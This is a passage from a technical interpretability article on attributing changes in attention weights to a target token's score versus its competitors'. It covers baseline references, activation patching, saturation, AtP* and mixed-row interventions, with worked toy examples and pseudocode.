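Lee removes the baseline by subtracting the row's mean score, which gives the same result as subtracting the row's mean log p from log p. This works well for describing a single row, but it has a drawback for splitting a change, because the mean includes the target. If the target's score rises by 1 in a row of three, the mean rises by a third, so the target's part is 0.667 and the competitors' part is +0.333, even though the competitors' scores did not change.

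The other drawback is that the mean counts every token equally, however little weight it has. Suppose the toy row also contains 97 background tokens with scores of −10, and an intervention lowers all of them to −12. The target's weight rises by only about 0.0002, but the row mean falls by 1.94, so the split gives large, opposite effects of about +1.94 to the target and −1.94 to the competitors.

The split also depends on which tokens go into the mean. Lee defines one version over the tokens that the receiving position can attend to and another over all positions, including the later ones that the mask hides. The second version has simpler algebra, but a masked token's score cannot affect any weight in the row, so a researcher splitting a change should leave those tokens out.

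**The mean of the competitors.** Leaving the target out of the average solves the first drawback. If only the target's score changes, the whole change is attributed to the target and none to the competitors. The background tokens are still a problem, because the fall in their scores would lower this mean by 1.96. In the main example, the two means give the same split only because the target's rise of 1 happens to equal the average rise of its competitors.

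Using an attention-weighted mean as the reference keeps tokens with negligible attention from dominating it. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for this choice. When a query changes very slightly, the resulting change in the head's output depends on the keys only through their distance from the attention-weighted mean key. For larger changes, the weights in Liang and colleagues' rule, which draw on both runs, make the average score change equal to the change in log Z. The target's part is then the change in log p_t, which brings back the double count from the log-ratio identity.

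Researchers call the first token the attention sink because spare attention collects on it. In one head of LLaMA-3.2-1B that Lee examined, its score averaged about 6.1 above the row mean, which gives it about 450 times the weight of a token at the mean. The sink is a natural baseline for asking whether a head attends to content at all, but using it as the reference assumes that its score is stable. If an intervention changes that score, the full change appears in the target's part with the opposite sign.

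Attention that a target gains also tends to come largely from the sink. *Inherited Heads* (2026) added a constant to the scores of one of six speech segments in Ultravox, a language model that takes audio. Of the attention that the segment gained, 41.2% came from the sink, 41.6% from prompt tokens and only 17.3% from the other five segments. These shares mostly reflect where the attention was beforehand, because raising one segment's scores multiplies every other weight in the row by the same factor. The experiment did not include changing the sink's score alone, which would have been informative because lowering that score raises the weights of all the segments by the same factor and leaves the competition between them unchanged.

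*Copy Suppression* (2023) uses a single competing token as the reference. It studies why a head in GPT-2 small attends to "Mary" rather than "John" in prompts like the one about the store, and it analyzes the difference between the two scores. Both scores use the same query, so their difference equals the query multiplied by the difference between the two keys. This difference breaks down into contributions from earlier components just as a single score does. Circuit tracing, which *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies to individual prompts, also requires choosing a baseline.

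Using a named rival's score as the reference is useful for comparing two tokens but is a poor choice for the whole row. In the table, it gives the competitors a part of +0.265, because subtracting the rival's score removes the rival's own rise and leaves only the first token's fall of 2 relative to the rival.

### What every reference leaves unchanged

The log ratio of any two weights, log(p_t/p_c) = s_t − s_c, is the same under every reference, because a constant added to both scores cancels. In the example, the target's weight fell relative to the rival's and rose relative to the first token's under any reference. The target's log-odds are also the same, because changing the reference adds the same constant to s_t and to C.

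The result of running an intervention does not depend on the reference either. If writing a score of 3 into the base row raises the target's weight to 0.844, the weight is 0.844 whichever reference the researcher later uses to describe the change.

The total movement in a row also has a limit that holds under every shift. Lee (2026) proves in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* that the absolute changes in a row's weights add up to no more than the largest absolute change in score. In the example, that limit is 2 before the shift and 1.5 after it. A step in Lee's proof gives a tighter limit, half the gap between the largest and smallest score changes. This is 1 both before and after the shift, and the actual movement is 0.486. If every score changes by the same amount, the tighter limit is zero, which is correct because the weights don't change.

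### Are raw scores the natural choice?

A head does compute 3, 3 and 0, never 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, so one could object that the raw scores have a better claim than any reference a researcher invents. *Architecture Before the Formula* stresses that the free constant is a property of softmax and does not make different query and key computations the same. Scores are even better defined than the vectors behind them, because multiplying a head's queries by an invertible matrix and its keys by the matching inverse changes both sets of vectors but none of the scores.

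The objection fails because nothing after softmax depends on the constant. A uniform shift is also easy to produce. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) shows that a bias vector shared by all tokens can add a constant to each row of a score table, which doesn't change the softmax output. In an attention head, adding a vector b to every key shifts every score in the row for query q by q·b/√d.

Two models can therefore behave identically and still give opposite splits. Suppose that they differ only in a vector b that one of them adds to all the keys of a head. Let b be perpendicular to the base run's query, and let the intervention's change in the query satisfy Δq·b/√d = −1.5. Both models compute (2, 1, 0) in the base run. After the intervention, one computes (3, 3, 0) and the other (1.5, 1.5, −1.5). Their outputs match on every prompt, but the raw scores give the target +1 in one model and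 −0.5 in the other. (In a model with rotary embeddings, b has to come in after the rotation, which would otherwise turn it differently at each position.)

The argument is weaker when an intervention doesn't change the query. Then b adds the same constant in both runs and drops out of every Δs, so raw scores are a reasonable reference for an edit to one key. They can still be misleading if the intervention itself shifts all the keys in the same direction. A change from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 1) leaves attention unchanged, but the raw scores give log-odds parts of +1 and −1 and Shapley shares of +0.211 and −0.211.

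Patching a whole query or a whole key has the same effect in both matched models, because b then contributes equally to every score in the row. Copying a single score between runs with different queries has a different effect in each model. The copied target score is 3 in one model, giving a weight of 0.844, and 1.5 in the other, giving a weight of 0.547.

Raw score changes can also be a poor guide to changes in attention in real heads. In their introspection experiments, Zou and colleagues found that the query part of the score change was 0.63 to 1.63 times the size of the key part across the whole context. But removing the key part altered the attention distribution 3 to 7 times as much as removing the query part, as measured by KL divergence. They describe the query part as broad and shallow, spread over many positions. Adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves attention unchanged,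 so a change spread almost evenly across the row has little effect.

### A rule for choosing

The reference should be whatever the question treats as fixed, and the researcher should choose it before looking at the result.

- If the question is why a head prefers one token to another, the difference between their two scores answers it and no split is necessary.
- If an intervention edits one key and leaves the query unchanged, raw scores are fine.
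- If the question is whether attention moved between content and the sink, the first token is the right reference, provided that the researcher also reports how its score changed relative to the other tokens.
- If the question is whether the target became a better match than ordinary text, a fixed set of background tokens with a meaningful share of the weight is better than the whole row.

When the query has changed and the question suggests no baseline, it is safer to leave out the split and report only the change in log-odds and the target's score differences from its main competitors.

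Every mean of the row's scores, and log Z too, changes by an amount between the smallest and largest score changes in the row. The target's part is therefore positive under all of these references if its score rose more than any competitor's, and negative under all of them if its score rose least. In the example, the target's rise of 1 lies between the first token's 0 and the rival's 2, so its part can have either sign, and a claim that the target's own score helped or hurt it would have to name the reference.

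## Why does ordinary activation patching mix the two effects?

Measuring the two effects separately requires a row of attention scores that combines the target's score from one run with the competitors' scores from the other. Ordinary activation patching rarely produces such a row because it copies a vector from one run into another, and that vector is usually used to compute many scores at once and often the values as well.

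### What each patch moves

The table below shows one head's attention row for one receiving position. We assume that the source token comes before the receiving position and that the head is in the first layer to read the patched vector.

| Patch | Scores it changes in the row | Weights it changes | Values it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at the receiving position | All, through the query (and that position's own score through its key too) | All | The receiving position's own |
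| Residual stream at a source token | That token's | All | That token's |
| Query | All | All | None |
| Key of a source token | That token's | All | None |
| Value of a source token | None | None | That token's |
| Whole row of attention weights | None, because the patch overrides softmax | All | None |
| Head output | None | None | None; it replaces the weighted sum of the values |

A key patch is the closest to a clean test because it changes one score and leaves the values unchanged. A residual-stream patch at a source token also changes only one score, but it changes what the head copies from that token, so the model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to attention.

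A residual-stream patch stays in the stream, so every later head reads it, and the heads in between can carry it to the receiving position and change the query there. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove a result about attention to a patched token, but only for the first layer that reads the patch, where the query and the competing scores don't depend on the patch. With one task left out, attention to the patched position rose most in that first layer at only 36% to 66% of the places they patched before the last word, depending on the model. At the rest, it rose most in a later layer, where the competing scores may also have changed.

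Another problem is that query and key patches can create scores that occur in neither run. Suppose queries and keys are single numbers. In the base run, the query is 1 and the keys are 2, 1 and 0, which gives the toy row (2, 1, 0). In the intervened run, the query is 1.5 and the keys are 2, 2 and 0, which gives (3, 3, 0).

| Run | Scores | Target's weight | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | |
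| New query only | 3, 1.5, 0 | 0.786 | +0.612 |
| New rival key only | 2, 2, 0 | 0.468 | −0.814 |
| Both | 3, 3, 0 | 0.488 | −0.735 |

The rival's score is 1 in one run and 3 in the other, but it is 1.5 under one patch and 2 under the other. Neither patched row is a mixed row, and the two changes in log-odds add up to −0.202 instead of −0.735. The missing part comes from the product of the query change and the key change, which raises the rival's score only when both changes are made together.

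A patched run combines states from two prompts, so its output can fall outside the range between the outputs of those prompts. Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the residual stream at the adjective and the verb of short film reviews into the run on a review with the opposite sentiment. In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, this moved the answer about 120% as far as replacing the entire review did. None of the other six models they tested overshot, and the experiment does not show that softmax caused the excess.

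Patching a whole row of attention weights removes the problem with values but, as in the persuasion experiment described earlier, it cannot show which token's score changed.

A head-output patch cannot even separate attention from values. Suppose the target's value is 1 and the other two tokens' values are 0, so the head's output equals the target's attention weight. Changing the scores from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 3, 0) lowers the output from 0.665 to 0.488. Keeping the original weights and reducing the target's value from 1 to 0.734 would lower it by the same amount. Restoring the old output gives the same result in both cases.

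It is therefore useful to patch the parts of a head separately. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, patched the query, key, value and output of every head at every token position. They included the output because results from patching the other three can be misleading about what a head does. For example, if the two prompts produce the same query, patching it has no effect, even when the query is essential to what the head does.

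### Editing a single weight

To study what one token contributes, a researcher can directly edit its score before softmax or its weight after softmax, instead of copying the value from another run. The two edits give different results.

Editing after softmax means setting the target's weight to 0 and leaving the others unchanged. In the toy row, the remaining weights are 0.245 and 0.090, which sum to 0.335. Softmax could not produce these weights from any scores, because its outputs always sum to 1. Editing before softmax means replacing the target's score with minus infinity, as the mask does for later tokens. Softmax then divides the target's 0.665 between the other two in proportion to their original weights, raising them to 0.731 and 0.269.

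Suppose the target's value is 1, the rival's is −1 and the first token's is 0, so the output is 0.421. Setting the target's weight to zero after softmax removes the target's contribution and gives −0.245. Masking the target's score also increases the rival's weight and gives −0.731, so the measured effect of removing the target depends heavily on the competitors' values.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work out the second kind of edit for a whole passage. They wanted to know which earlier steps a model relies on when it writes the next step of its reasoning (its chain of thought). Their main method deletes a step from the text and runs the model again to see how much less probable the later steps become. That takes a full run for every deletion, so they also explored a cheaper method:

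1. Run the model once on the full text and store the attention weights in one layer.
2. For each step, remove its tokens' scores in every head of that layer. If the step's tokens held a total weight of P, every remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − P).
3. Recompute the heads' outputs with these weights and pass them through a much shorter network, which consists mainly of one feed-forward block and the model's final output layer.

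They describe step 2 as an approximation to deleting the text. A real deletion would also change the keys and values of all later text, because the model computed them while attending to the deleted text. The approximation takes less compute but leaves those keys and values unchanged, so its simple rescaling would miss any rise or fall in the later text's scores that a real deletion could cause. With rotary position embeddings, a real deletion also shortens the distance between the receiving position and everything before the deleted text, which changes those scores too.

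In an older method, *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) weaken a token without removing it. They multiply the token's scores by 1 − f before softmax, in every head and layer, and leave the values unchanged. They set f to 0.9 after searching over possible settings. To explain a prediction, they weaken each token in turn and measure how much the model's error on the predicted word grows. With the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", weakening "burgers" raised the error on "fries" from 1.72 to 14.2, the largest increase for any token. They found that weakening tokens gave better explanations than masking them completely.

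Multiplication has an awkward consequence that subtraction would not have. A uniform shift of the scores leaves every weight unchanged, but it does change the result of this edit:

| Row before the edit | Target's weight before | Target's score after multiplying by 0.1 | Target's weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.2 | 0.247 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.665 | 1.2 | 0.00004 |
| −1, −2, −3 | 0.665 | −0.1 | 0.830 |

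The same edit cuts the weight by more than half in the first row, nearly eliminates it in the second, and increases it in the third. An edit meant to suppress a token can therefore raise its weight if the score is negative, and the size of the effect depends on the row's arbitrary level. Adding a constant to one score, or removing the score, has the same effect at every level.

Masking one token can also have almost no effect when another token carries the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this attention self-repair. If the target and the rival both have a value of 1 and the first token has a value of 0, the toy head's output is 0.910. Masking only the rival lowers it to 0.881, and masking only the target lowers it to 0.731, because most of the freed weight moves to the other copy. Masking both lowers it to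 0, so masking tokens one at a time would underestimate the importance of both.

Deiseroth and colleagues had the same problem with images, where an object often covers many of the patches that the model treats as tokens. They therefore weakened a token together with the tokens whose embeddings resemble it. This helps show that the content matters, but it changes even more scores at once.

### How the corrupted prompt moves the competitors

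In activation patching, the corrupted prompt determines which scores differ between the runs. Researchers often choose a prompt that changes the correct answer, which tends to move the target's score and a competitor's score in opposite directions.

In the prompts about Mary and John, Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer. The Name Movers, which put an average weight of 0.58 on the correct name in the clean prompts, then attend to "John" in the same way, so "Mary" loses attention while "John" gains it. In a toy version, the row of scores would change from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0). The target's weight falls from 0.665 to 0.245, and its log-odds fall by 1.814. If scores are measured relative to the first token, the target's own score accounts for 1 of that fall and the rival's for 0.814. Patching the query back restores the full weight,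 and a researcher could easily report that the query "recognises Mary", although nearly half of the effect comes from the score for "John".

Adding noise makes the two effects even harder to separate, because attention also moves to tokens that have no part in the task. When Zhang and Nanda added random noise to the embedding of the second "John" instead, the Name Movers gave an average of 0.26 of their attention to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". That left 0.53 for the rest of the text, compared with at most 0.42 in the clean run. We can't tell from the weights whether the names' scores fell or the other tokens' scores rose.

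Zhang and Nanda then restored the values of the S-Inhibition Heads, which feed the Name Movers' queries. When the prompt was corrupted by swapping a name, this brought the logit difference back to 1.04, on a scale where 1 is the clean run, and nearly restored the Name Movers' attention. When it was corrupted with noise, the logit difference reached only 0.49, and the attention pattern stayed broken. They suspect that the noise sends other corrupted information into the Name Movers, which one patch cannot undo. A patch that restores part of the query leaves the rest of the query and the keys, which also set the row's scores, at values that neither prompt would normally produce.

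The result also depends on which words the researcher corrupts. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they found only one of the three Name Movers, even with the logit difference as the measure. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", they found all three with almost every method they tried. They explain the difference by saying that the two choices trace different information. Replacing the second "John" traces which name, or which position, the model should choose, while replacing the first two names shows where the model processes the names themselves. For a Name Mover, the first choice probably acts mostly through the query, and the second through the keys and values at the names. The same head can therefore look unimportant or important depending on which of its inputs the prompts change.

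### How a vector's length rescales the scores

Most current transformers normalise the residual stream just before each attention layer, dividing the vector at each position by its length. LayerNorm, one common version, first subtracts the mean of the vector's entries. The length depends on everything in the vector, including information that a head does not read. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* notes that some studies nevertheless leave normalisation out, on the grounds that it only changes the scale.

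Suppose that a patch at the receiving position adds a vector at a right angle to the existing one and three quarters as long. The total length grows by a factor of 1.25. If the head reads nothing in the added direction, its query keeps the same direction but shrinks to 0.8 of its size, and so does every score in the row. The toy row becomes (1.6, 0.8, 0), and the target's weight falls from 0.665 to 0.606. Splitting the change in log-odds by raw scores attributes −0.4 to the target and +0.142 to the competitors. The patch changed only the amount of unrelated information stored at the position, but this split makes the head look worse at recognising the target.

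Multiplying every score by the same factor changes the gaps between them, whereas adding the same amount to every score does not. The larger the factor, the more the attention weights concentrate on the highest score. Patching the query vector doesn't avoid this problem, because the copied query keeps its scale from the other run.

Changing the length of the activation vector at a source token rescales only that token's key and value, which can change which token gets the most attention. If the target's score is 2.0 and a competing token's is 1.9, shrinking the target's key by 10% lowers its score to 1.8, below the competitor's. Changing the length at the receiving position multiplies every score by the same positive number, so their order stays the same.

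*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* tested how often such switches happen in models trained to add numbers. When the lengths of the vectors changed by up to 10%, attention concentrated on one token moved to a different token in about 1% of cases. The lengths varied by no more than about 20% in 90% of cases in these models. Switches are therefore uncommon, at least in small models trained on arithmetic, but a smaller rescaling is enough to distort a split. Normalising the queries and keys instead of the residual stream would remove the interference, but models built this way generalised less well to unfamiliar problems.

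### Saturation

A weight near 0 or 1 hardly responds to a change in score, so even a correct patch can give a misleading answer. Suppose the target has a weight of 0.99. If its score falls by 3, the weight falls to 0.831. If the competitors' scores all rise by 3 instead, the weight also falls to 0.831. If both happen, it falls to 0.197. The losses from patching each side separately add up to 0.318, but the actual loss is 0.793. More than half of that loss appears only when both sides change.

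The table shows how much the target's weight changes when only its own score changes. The last column uses the softmax derivative with respect to that score, p(1 − p).

| Weight before | Change in score | Weight after | Estimate from the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.731 | 0.750 |
| 0.99 | −1 | 0.973 | 0.980 |
| 0.99 | −6 | 0.197 | 0.931 |
| 0.001 | +1 | 0.0027 | 0.0020 |
| 0.001 | +10 | 0.957 | 0.011 |

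Tanyel and Ayvaz give a rule for tokens with a small attention weight α. If the competing scores stay fixed, a token's score must rise by about log(1/α) for its weight to reach about one half, and the weight stays small below that point. This is because the token's log-odds start at log α − log(1 − α), which is close to −log(1/α), and raising its score by δ adds δ to the log-odds. For a weight of 0.01, log(1/α) is 4.6. A rise of 3.6 takes the weight to about 0.27, and a rise of 5.6 takes it to about 0.73. A patch that raises the score by only 2 would give the token a weight of about 0.07, and a researcher might conclude that the patch had nothing to do with attention.

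They use the rule to explain a puzzle about distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that learns a direction in the residual stream and patches only the part of the vector along it. These patches often change a model's answer more than patching the whole vector does, even though the whole vector contains the part. Attention offers one possible explanation. Let a be the direction that raises the head's score for the patched token, and let Δ be the difference between the two runs' vectors. Patching the whole vector changes the score by a·Δ, which is zero if a and Δ are perpendicular. Patching only the part along the direction halfway between a and Δ then raises the score by half the product of their lengths. If that increase is well above log(1/α), the head starts attending to a token that it ignored in both runs.

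Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by repeating the patches with attention frozen, so that every head's weights, from the patched layer onwards, kept their values from the unpatched run. Across 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six models with up to a billion parameters, whole-vector patches kept 90% of their total effect. Freezing removed 39% of the total effect of the learned patches, and 58% of the amount by which they exceeded the whole-vector patches. For the word "cherished" in a film review, in the eleventh layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the learned patch moved the answer 86% as far as replacing the whole review did, while the whole-vector patch moved it only 9% as far. With attention frozen, the learned patch also moved it only 9% as far.

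These figures suggest that ordinary patches acted mostly through values on these tasks, while learned patches relied much more on changing attention. The 0.90 warrants caution because it is a total over many locations, including late ones at the last word, where little attention remains to change. The share also varied between tasks. For the learned patches, freezing removed 57% to 72% of the effect in the median task on negative polarity (words such as "ever" that need a "no" earlier in the sentence) and similar long-range dependencies, but only 16% to 26% on subject–verb agreement. The paper's rule also did no better than three much simpler measures at predicting where the learned patches would act through attention. Freezing holds the whole row of attention weights in place, so it separates the effect of weights from that of values, but not the effect of the target's score from that of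 competing scores.

### Attribution patching and AtP\*

Saturation causes larger errors when researchers estimate the effects of patches instead of running them. Patching components one at a time takes one model run per component, and Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model from Google DeepMind. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each activation, it multiplies the difference between the corrupted and clean values by the gradient of the output measure in the clean run. The estimate is exact only if the measure changes linearly between the two values.

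When a head is saturated, the gradient can greatly underestimate the effect of a patch. Suppose a target has an attention weight of 0.99 and its score falls by 6 in the corrupted run. The gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.059, but it actually falls by 0.793. The query and key that caused the drop would appear near the bottom of the ranking. Researchers run real patches only on the highest-ranked activations, so they catch false alarms but never test the activations that the estimates missed.

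Kramár and colleagues fix this for queries and keys by computing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what follows. For a query, the steps are:

1. Run the model on both prompts. Store the queries from the corrupted run, and the keys and weights from the clean run.
2. Combine each corrupted query with the clean keys, and apply softmax to get the weights that the patched head would have.
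3. Subtract the clean weights, multiply each difference by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

For a key, the method needs the new weights in every row that can attend to the token. Computing these naively for T keys takes a number of operations proportional to T³. Kramár and colleagues reduced this to T². Their method follows from the rule for updating a row after a single score change. Let r be the factor from that rule, g_t the gradient with respect to the target's weight, and ḡ the average of all the gradients in the row, weighted by the clean weights. The total in step 3 then equals (1 − 1/r)(g_t − ḡ), and ḡ has to be computed only once per row, whichever key changes. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

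The full method, called AtP\*, includes a second correction for a different problem. An activation can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can make the estimated total close to zero. AtP\* reduces this problem by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, with that layer's contribution to the gradient removed, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates.

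They tested AtP\* on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using the negative log probability of the correct next word as the measure. One pair of prompts asked for the country of a city, Barcelona in one prompt and Beijing in the other. Another pair used a sentence about Michael and Jessica like the ones about Mary and John, and a third was unrelated snippets of ordinary text. They also used a set of 120 pairs made from six names. In each test they ran real patches to find out which activations mattered most, then counted how many forward passes each method would need to find and confirm them.

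AtP\* performed best, followed by attribution patching. On the city prompts in the 12-billion-parameter model, plain attribution patching badly underestimated the effects of many queries and keys. Many of these had patches that changed a weight by a large amount, as saturation predicts. Recomputing the softmax brought most of the improvement. The extra backward passes sometimes took more compute than their benefit justified, and averaging over many prompts reduced that benefit. Attribution patching and AtP\* were only slightly less effective on the unrelated snippets. The tests are narrow, since most used a single pair of prompts in one family of models.

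The correction estimates a patch's effect on attention much more accurately, but it doesn't change the patch, so a corrupted query still moves every score in the row. Liang and colleagues avoid the same error by using a slope that spans both runs. When attention falls from 0.99 to 0.197, with the competitors merged into one, their slope is 0.132 instead of 0.0099, and 0.132 × 6 gives the true loss of 0.793.

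Neither approach helps with self-repair. The slope of a head's output with respect to one token's score is that token's weight times the difference between its value and the head's current output. In the example with two copies of the same information, the slope for the target is 0.665 × (1 − 0.910), or 0.060. If the rival's value were 0, the slope would be 0.223. The gradient is small because the target's value is close to what the head already outputs. The exact patch also has a small effect, because the weight moves to the other copy. A better approximation of the patch can't recover an effect that the patch doesn't have, but changing both scores together can.

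### The same problem in the output softmax

A language model also uses softmax at its output to turn one logit per word into probabilities. There too, a word's probability can change because its own logit changed or because another word's did. Zhang and Nanda's comparison of probability with the logit difference is therefore a useful analogy for attention.

In GPT-2 small, two heads called Negative Name Movers push the model away from the correct name. Zhang and Nanda looked for them by patching each head's clean output into the corrupted run, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. They detected both heads when they measured the effect on the logit difference, but missed head 11.10 when they measured the effect on probability. In the corrupted run the model gave "Mary" an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it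 by more than 0.03. The threshold was −0.027, and head 11.10 reached −0.022. When they used noise as the corruption, the probability was 0.13, so it had more room to fall, and they detected both heads with it. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability dropped to 0.0005 and they detected neither head with it, although they still detected both with the logit difference.

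The logit difference avoids this floor because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, and the softmax denominator cancels in that ratio, just as Z cancels when one attention weight is divided by another. A head that raises the logits of all names equally therefore does not change the logit difference, but it would raise the probability of "Mary" by taking probability from words that are not names. Zhang and Nanda regard such a head as important but not part of the mechanism that chooses between the names.

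The choice of measure can also change where an effect seems to happen. Zhang and Nanda patched the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as the one about the Eiffel Tower. Measured by probability, the last word of the subject accounted for 4.33 times as much of the effect as the middle words did. Measured by logit difference on the same patched runs, the ratio was 1.22. A patch has a larger effect on the probability when the probability is on the steep part of its curve, and the same is true of an attention weight.

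Tanyel and Ayvaz found a similar distortion in training. In one set of sentences, the model gave the word "ever" a probability of only 0.003 to 0.006 before the patch. They trained DAS to make a different word more probable. Lowering the logit of "ever" accounted for most of the largest possible change in log-odds, but it barely affected the other word's probability, so it contributed almost nothing to the training objective. The learned direction therefore produced a much smaller change in log-odds than was possible.

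Kramár and colleagues note that the logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks, and there may be no natural choice if several endings are plausible. The difference between two attention scores has the same drawback when a row contains many competitors. The target's log-odds compare it with all the competitors together, without requiring the researcher to pick one. They also have no floor near zero.

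## Which interventions change only one side?

Editing the scores just before softmax is the most direct way to change one side. Copying only the target's score from the intervened run into the base run produces one mixed row, and copying all the other scores instead produces the second. Researchers more often edit the keys and queries that produce the scores, but this separates the two sides only in some cases.

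### Building mixed rows from saved scores

The procedure below handles one head at one receiving position. The two prompts have to line up token by token.

```
old    = this head's scores at this position in the base run
new    = the same scores in the intervened run
values = this head's values in the base run

old = old - reference(old)
new = new - reference(new)

for target_from in (old, new):
    for competitors_from in (old, new):
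        row = competitors_from, with the target's score from target_from
        weights     = softmax(row)
        log_odds    = target's score - logsumexp(competitors' scores)
        head_output = sum(weights * values)
        answer      = base run continued from this head with head_output
        record the target's weight, log_odds and answer

interaction = answer(new, new) - answer(new, old)
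              - answer(old, new) + answer(old, old)
```

The researcher has to subtract the reference before mixing the scores, because the two mixed rows depend on it.

All four cells use the base run's values, so any difference between them comes from attention. The output measure can be anything, such as the logit difference. In the toy example, the target, rival and first token have values of 1, −1 and 0, and their scores change from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 3, 0).

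| Target's score | Competitors' scores | Head output |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.421 |
| New | Old | 0.730 |
| Old | New | −0.446 |
| New | New | 0 |

The interaction is 0.137 in the output and 0.050 in the target's weight. Weight moves between two tokens with opposite values here, so the output changes by more than the target's weight does. A researcher should therefore report the interaction separately for the weight and the model's answer.

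Three results are known in advance and can be used to test the code. The all-old cell must reproduce the base run exactly, so the procedure needs only three extra runs. The all-new cell must reproduce the intervened run's attention weights, but it need not reproduce its answer, because the intervention may also have changed the values or other heads. The interaction in log-odds must be zero.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) reports similar tests of its attention-editing code. Replacing a layer's activations with themselves changed nothing, every row of weights summed to one, and the rewritten attention function matched the original model's output scores to within 0.00006 on 48 test items.

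The code computes the log-odds from the scores because a computer may round a weight very close to 1 to exactly 1, which makes log(p/(1−p)) undefined. Huang and colleagues use a similar method for tokens with nearly all the weight, adding up the other tokens' exponentials on a logarithmic scale.

The design follows from the algebra of softmax, but no published study seems to have used it in exactly this form. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) come closest in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model, an image of a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked for the letter inside a named shape. In the heads they patched, they recomputed the image tokens' scores using keys from a different image and left the text tokens' scores and all the values unchanged.

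The resulting row mixes scores from two sets of keys. The query is the same, so the patch avoids the arbitrary constant that a changed query can add to a row. But the patch separates image tokens from text tokens, and it changes the scores of both the panel the question is about and the other panels, which are its main competitors. Replacing the keys of one panel's tokens at a time would come much closer to separating a target from its competitors.

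### Patching keys or the query in one row

If an intervention changes only keys, patching keys gives the same result as mixing scores. The query is the same in both runs, so copying the new key of the target or a competitor reproduces its new score exactly. If the query changes too, the two methods give different results.

| Edit in one receiving row | Scores that change | What the result measures |
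|---|---|---|
| Target's key | Target's | The new target key, read with the old query |
| Competitors' keys | All competitors' | The new competing keys, read with the old query |
| Query | All | The new query's effect on both sides together |
| Target's saved score | Target's | The target's whole change, relative to the reference |
| Competitors' saved scores | All competitors' | The competitors' whole change, relative to the reference |

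In the earlier example with single-number queries and keys, the target's score rises from 2 to 3 because the query rises from 1 to 1.5, while the target's key stays at 2. Patching the target's key therefore changes nothing. A researcher who relied on that patch would conclude that the target's side had no effect, even though the target's score rose by 1.

A query patch generally cannot isolate either side because every score in the row depends on the query. But a patch that shifts all the competitors' scores by the same amount and the target's score by a different amount has the same effect on attention as changing the target's score alone. Huang and colleagues' linear solve for requested weight ratios can search for such a patch by requesting the same change in the target's ratio to every competitor. However, a query with 128 entries can satisfy at most 128 independent requests, and a row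 of 1,000 tokens requires 999. When the requests conflict, the solve returns only the closest fit, and Huang and colleagues say researchers must then report the remaining error.

An artificial key edit is easier to construct. The target's score is q·k/√d, so adding (δ√d/|q|²)·q to its key, where q is the query and |q| its length, raises the score by exactly δ. If the edit is applied in only one row, no other score changes. The edit can therefore turn the base row into the mixed row with the target's new score. However, the edited key may be unlike any that the model produces.

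Key patches also need to be confined to one row and one head, because every later position uses the same key and replacing it everywhere changes many rows. In a small arithmetic task, *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) replaces one input token's key and value only in the rows that produce the output digits, without replacing the queries. Because the test replaces the value along with the key, it shows whether the information passes through that route, but not whether attention or the value carries it.

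Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. In Qwen3-VL-8B, four heads share each set of keys and values, so patching a shared key would affect all four. Gandikota and colleagues instead recompute the scores for one head. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids the problem by patching each head's output, which is simpler but combines the effects of attention and values.

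Some published key patches come close to testing the target's side alone. *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) studies hybrid models, which combine attention with other kinds of layers. It damages the information stored at a source token, then restores one clean activation inside a later attention layer. Restoring the source token's key recovered much more of the answer than restoring its value, the query, or a different token's key. Restoring one key changes only one score in the row, so this is good evidence that the damage lowered attention to that token through its own key.

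Gandikota and colleagues patched queries and keys separately and together. They chose pairs of images and questions so that each kind of transferred information would lead to a different letter. All the patches acted on heads processing the shape's name in the question.

| Patch from the other run | Expected answer if the patch works | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads | Letter inside the other question's shape, in the current image | 81.0% |
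| Image keys of 8 heads | Letter in the panel where the other image has the requested shape | 83.1% |
| Both | Letter in the panel that held the other run's answer | 95.0% |
| Image values of 16 heads | No change | 95.4% |

The queries carried what the model was looking for, and the keys carried what was where. This is convincing because the two patches produced different, predictable answers. But each patch could have worked by raising the new panel's score, lowering the old panel's score, or both.

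### Key against query in the introspection study

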